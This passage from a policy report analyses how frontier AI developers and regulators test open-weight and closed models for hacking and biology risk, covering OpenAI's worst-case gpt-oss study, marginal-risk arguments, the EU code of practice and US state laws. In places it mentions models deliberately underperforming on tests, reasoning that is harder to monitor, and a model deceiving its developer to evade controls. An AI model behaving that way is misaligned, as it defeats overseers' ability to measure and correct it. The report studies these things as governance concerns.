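Both outside reports appeared after 4 November. The developer of a closed model can still act on late results, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier for Fable 5 after Amazon's report, but the tests that matter for an open-weight model have to come before its weights are published. Moonshot left 12 days between launching K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August to test and strengthen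 its controls. METR had about as long with Mythos 5.1, but that model's developer could still change the safeguards afterwards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had tried a more direct method a year earlier. Before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

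They made one version that almost never refused, and others with extra training in each field. They then compared these versions with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High.

In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored below it on the rest. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though another usually came close. In hacking, the extra training barely helped. The modified model scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early.

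According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model had not reached the High level in either field, and OpenAI released the original model. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang had reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent.

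Unlike Moonshot's comparison, this design measures what the release decision depends on, but it only estimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had little training data, none of it on real zero-days, and they acknowledge that better supporting software might have raised the scores. The reassuring hacking result from 2025 also depended on the model they tested being a poor agent. K3.1 Pro is a far better agent, so that result cannot be assumed to hold for it.

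The experiment also gives some evidence about removing training data. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. Moonshot made deeper cuts and reported a modest effect. Two cases are thin evidence, but neither suggests that removing data can keep a strong general model weak in one field.

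### How far open models lag

The less open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the less time defenders have between when an ability first appears and when it becomes generally available. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) estimated the lag in October, a week before K3.1 Pro appeared. AISI had estimated it in July from tests of single hacking skills and attacks on simulated networks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used general benchmark scores to measure how long ago the best closed model had reached the same level.

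| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

AISI's December result fits the longer estimates for hacking, since the weights of K3.1 Pro came out about five months after Mythos 5. They also came out almost seven months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, near the lower end of the 6 to 18 months Anthropic had expected rivals to need.

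Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, a lag of six and a half months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open models can. After a year at the same lag, open models would handle tasks nearly six times as long as they could at the start of that year.

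The gap looked wider in the summer, when the US centre CAISI and AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3. NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before Moonshot published K3's weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, all of it partial credit. TechInformed reports that it took full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20. The evaluators based their overall estimate on ExploitBench alone because K3's hosting limited what they could run.

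The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because of its training data. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would have contained little about hacking. If this explanation is right, the safeguards on Fable, a closed model, also limited K3's hacking ability, but only briefly. Three months later, K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's test.

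### The argument from marginal risk

Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and justified the release partly on the grounds that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. The reasoning is sound for a single release, because if an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one denies it to defenders and researchers without stopping attackers.

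However, how much K3.1 Pro added depends on the baseline. DeepSeek's model was already ahead on Moonshot's own test, so K3.1 Pro added nothing there. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach its level on AISI's networks, so it may have added a great deal by that measure.

Closed models are a particularly doubtful baseline. In 2025, OpenAI could reasonably treat o3's full hacking ability as available to attackers, because o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tests. By late 2026, the public versions of the strongest closed models blocked exploit building. A comparison with those models' full ability therefore understates what an open release gives to unvetted users.

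The baseline for marginal risk also rises as developers publish stronger models. SecureBio had found the modified gpt-oss generally stronger in biology than DeepSeek's R1-0528, the best open-weight model at the time. Before OpenAI finished its assessment, Alibaba and Moonshot published models that came close to the modified gpt-oss. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself had not become safer. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers must also consider absolute risk, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

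*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. If developers had agreed to publish the weights only of models scoring at most eight points above the best open model, they could have published K3 but not GLM-5.3. However, three more releases that each gained eight points would have raised the highest open score from 32.2% to 56.2%, which is above GLM-5.3's score.

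Moonshot's comparison with closed models also sets no upper limit on how capable a published model can be. By 3 December, GPT-6 Astra had been public for three months. Under the same standard, Moonshot could now publish a model slightly less capable than Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical.

The marginal argument is easier to make for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, it is 84 days further behind than K3.1 Pro, so an attacker choosing by general ability would have little reason to prefer it. But general benchmarks cannot rule out a particular strength in biology or hacking, so those abilities still need to be tested.

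There is already evidence that the absolute level of capability matters. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says AI's cyber risks began to materialise with a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October. These disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders use the same tools to find flaws, and Lambert thinks much of the activity is an effort to patch software across the internet.

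A developer could avoid the problem of the rising baseline by setting an absolute limit, a level of ability above which it would not publish weights, whatever others had released. OpenAI's framework comes close to this, because a model rated High needs safeguards before release and most of those safeguards cannot accompany the weights. But a limit binds only the developers that adopt it. If DeepSeek or Z.ai published a comparable model anyway, Moonshot's decision to withhold its weights would protect few people. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause alone.

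## The EU code of practice and US state laws: testing as a legal duty

Because developers' own limits are voluntary, the European Union and three US states have made parts of the process a legal duty. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, and a code of practice sets out how. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them choose the tests.

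### Which models and risks the EU code covers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. A model is in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns this brief duty into ten commitments on safety and security.

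A developer that follows the code must always assess four risks:

- **CBRN:** the model makes an attack with these weapons much easier to carry out or much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber-offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding flaws and building exploits automatically.
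- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and assess any that it finds.

This list covers more risks than either Anthropic's or OpenAI's voluntary framework. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has none for manipulation. Samwald and colleagues also list "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an acceptable method, which weakens OpenAI's reason for not testing nuclear capability. But they treat CBRN as a single risk and don't specify whether biology tests alone would be enough.

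For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by itself would not meet this requirement for GPT-6 Astra, because Astra has already reached the framework's highest tier for hacking.

### What counts as an adequate test

The EU code sets standards for how developers test, but it doesn't name particular tests or set a pass mark. Results must be accurate within the test, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible by others. Developers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about can, and must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. If the case for release depends on safeguards, the developer must test those safeguards under attack, in as much depth as the case requires.

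Evaluators should have relevant expertise, enough computing power and time, and access to the version of the model with the fewest protections, such as a helpful-only model. Samwald and colleagues describe at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. METR and Apollo Research had half that or less with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Astra. Because the figure is an example rather than a fixed minimum, these tests did not necessarily fall short of the code, but a developer that relied heavily on them would have to explain why they were sufficient.

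The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators for each risk, unless the model is similarly safe or safer than one already assessed, or the developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty.

Outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. This requirement does not settle whether a firm that earns much of its income from contracts with one developer would qualify.

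After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal protections. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Such access would help outsiders check claims that they could not check while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, such as how many flaws an older model would have missed.

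### The decision to release

A developer may release a model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. Its reasoning must include a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that people manage to bypass. If it can't conclude this, it must withhold or restrict the model, or withdraw one already on the market, then add protections and assess the risks again.

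The developer sets out its case in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes:

- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- how the developer made the decision, including any influence from outside evaluators or governments;
- all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
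- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- any available reports from outside evaluators.

The first item would partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody knew what result would have changed Anthropic's mind about new biological weapons. But that information would go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

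The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. The developer must deliver the report by the time the model goes on the market, but can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it has given the office an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith. The office may therefore see most of the test results only after customers have the model. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the report's reasoning.

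### Reduced duties for similarly safe models

Developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of a model they have already assessed. A developer can avoid repeating the most demanding work by showing that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk.

The reference model must have gone through the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model in detail and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model has to meet three conditions. It must not create a materially different scenario for harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant up-to-date benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or a small gain that does not materially increase the risk. It must also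 have no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that materially increases the risk.

Suppose a developer distils a small model from a large one it has fully assessed, and compares the two on a quick test of 200 tasks for each risk. The figures are invented.

| Risk | Large model | Small model | Other relevant differences | Similarly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 56% | 41% | None | Yes |
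| Harmful manipulation | 62% | 45% | None | Yes |
| Cyber-offence | 40% | 44% | None | Doubtful |
| Loss of control | 30% | 22% | Reasoning is harder to monitor | No |

On CBRN and manipulation, the small model scores lower by more than chance would explain, so the developer does not need outside evaluators for those two risks and does not have to give them free access after release. The small model also scores lower on loss of control, but it does not qualify for the same exemptions there because staff would be less able to notice misconduct.

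The hacking result is harder to judge. With 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the four-point gap is about 10 points, so the small model could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better. Samwald and colleagues require a wide safety margin for measurement error, so this uncertainty counts against the exemption rather than letting the developer dismiss the gap as noise. With 2,000 tasks, the margin of error would shrink to about 3 points. If the gap remained, the developer would have to argue that a real gain in hacking ability did not materially increase the risk, or bring in outside evaluators.

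Even a model that qualifies on all four risks needs an assessment by its own developer and a Model Report that justifies the comparison. It is exempt from outside evaluation, routine six-monthly updates and the published summary.

Because the code treats each risk separately, Claude Opus 5 would have been a borderline case in biology, where it matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The allowance for small gains is weaker, because the code does not clearly prevent a developer from using each newly cleared model as the reference for the next. Small gains could then add up without an outside evaluation.

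The code also exempts developers from its rules on securing a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore reduced the security duties of any developer with a weaker closed model. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it means other companies' releases partly determine how much security the code requires.

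### Legal standing and enforcement

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, however. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they meet them.

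The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, nor are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, the Chinese developers of many of the strongest open-weight models. In its statement on signing, Anthropic praised flexible safety standards as a way to preserve innovation.

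The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million.

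It is less certain whether the AI Office can check the developers' work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is a small staff to examine long reports from more than 20 companies, let alone rerun their tests. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

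The Hugging Face break-in exposed another weakness. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The code's signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack with its own test, so if the break-in counted as a serious incident, the company's first report was due by 25 July.

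Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company keeps in-house, which could include the internal research model behind most of the attack.

### What the US states require

The state laws are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025); New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, so the three laws are very similar.

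All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The main duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, reduces risks and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far these evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card.

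A smaller company with an equally capable model needs to publish only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a risk assessment.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
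| Are there standards for tests? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside check | Evaluators test for each risk, with exceptions | Developer describes any it uses | Developer describes any it uses | The same, plus a yearly audit of compliance |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2–15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

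None of the three state laws specifies which tests to run, how thorough they must be or what score would block a release. A valid framework would almost certainly have to describe some form of assessment, but the developer could choose a short question set over a laboratory trial. The developer's commitments are then enforceable, so if its framework promises expert red-teaming before every major release and it skips this for one model, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. The developer can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

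The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duties further. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaped control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime. A model that builds exploits for a criminal who directs the attack himself appears to fall outside this definition. The EU code does cover this danger, which is the one Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to prevent. None of the state laws covers manipulation as such.

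Incident reporting duties are also narrow. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. On the known facts, the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

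The fines are also small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. A large developer may worry more about bad publicity or a later lawsuit than about such small fines.

### The Illinois audits

California's legislators also considered outside audits, but they dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, and raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Less than a year after California's governor signed SB 53, audits met much less opposition in Illinois, where SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according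 to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

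Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules, including its own framework, and doesn't have to test a model. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these audits as "safety audits of frontier AI models", which suggests more than the law requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) more accurately emphasizes the move from documents that developers write to independent verification. Such an audit could still have caught real failures, such as the lack of basic elicitation in some of Anthropic's early tests, if the framework had promised that elicitation.

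### Anthropic's legal framework

Anthropic now has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. It published the other, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and introduced it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed the law, partly because it lets developers decide how to implement their safety measures.

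Anthropic's two tiers for hacking appear in the legal framework but not in the voluntary policy. The tiers differ in whether large attacks still depend on people. This distinction closely resembles California's definition, which covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. If Anthropic chose it to match the law, that would help explain why Mythos 5.1 has a milder label than Astra despite its skill at building exploits.

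The law has therefore given Anthropic's hacking assessments a formal structure, but the company added the most important protections voluntarily.

A state can fine a developer for breaking the framework the law requires, but not for breaking a separate voluntary policy. The developer therefore has reason to put only promises it is sure to keep in the framework and its more ambitious ones in the policy. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits this somewhat, because a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how it follows its voluntary policy.

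### Who sets the thresholds?

Critics object that these laws let companies make the most important decision, which is where to set the threshold. A developer that sets its threshold high enough can test carefully, report honestly and still release a dangerous model. This objection applies fully to the state laws, which require developers to describe their thresholds but not to justify them.

California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that the main developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Mandatory reporting addresses this by making weak thresholds visible, but it doesn't require developers to raise them.

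Samwald and colleagues' code goes further and requires a developer to justify its tiers, include a safety margin and show why its method keeps the risks acceptable. The Commission can now challenge the developer's justification. This is a better reply, but it depends on officials who know enough to disagree, so the AI Office's small staff is a problem for the whole approach. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) is more optimistic and predicts that the code will push developers towards measurably safer practices.

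Anthropic has asked for stricter rules. In June 2026, two days before the US government restricted Fable 5 through export controls, it called on Congress to require independent safety testing and let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic also argued that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's proposal.

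### Can the rules keep up?

The other main objection is that fixed duties soon go out of date. A law that had named the best hacking tests of 2025 would now require tests on which the leading models score near the maximum.

Samwald and colleagues anticipated this by requiring methods that are at least "state of the art", which they define as going beyond accepted best practice, rather than naming tests. Developers must review their frameworks every year, and may use other methods that achieve equal or better safety. Because AI is developing so fast, readers should interpret unclear wording in light of its purpose. These provisions should keep the code useful for longer than a list of benchmarks would. They also make it harder to enforce, because experts can disagree about whether a test was state of the art, while it is easy to check whether a developer ran a test named in the law.

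The numerical limits are more likely to become outdated. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year. It would be no less dangerous, but it would fall below the states' limit, though not the EU's.

California's legislators acknowledged that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. In the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. At the pace of Anthropic's autumn releases, several generations of models could appear before a change became law.
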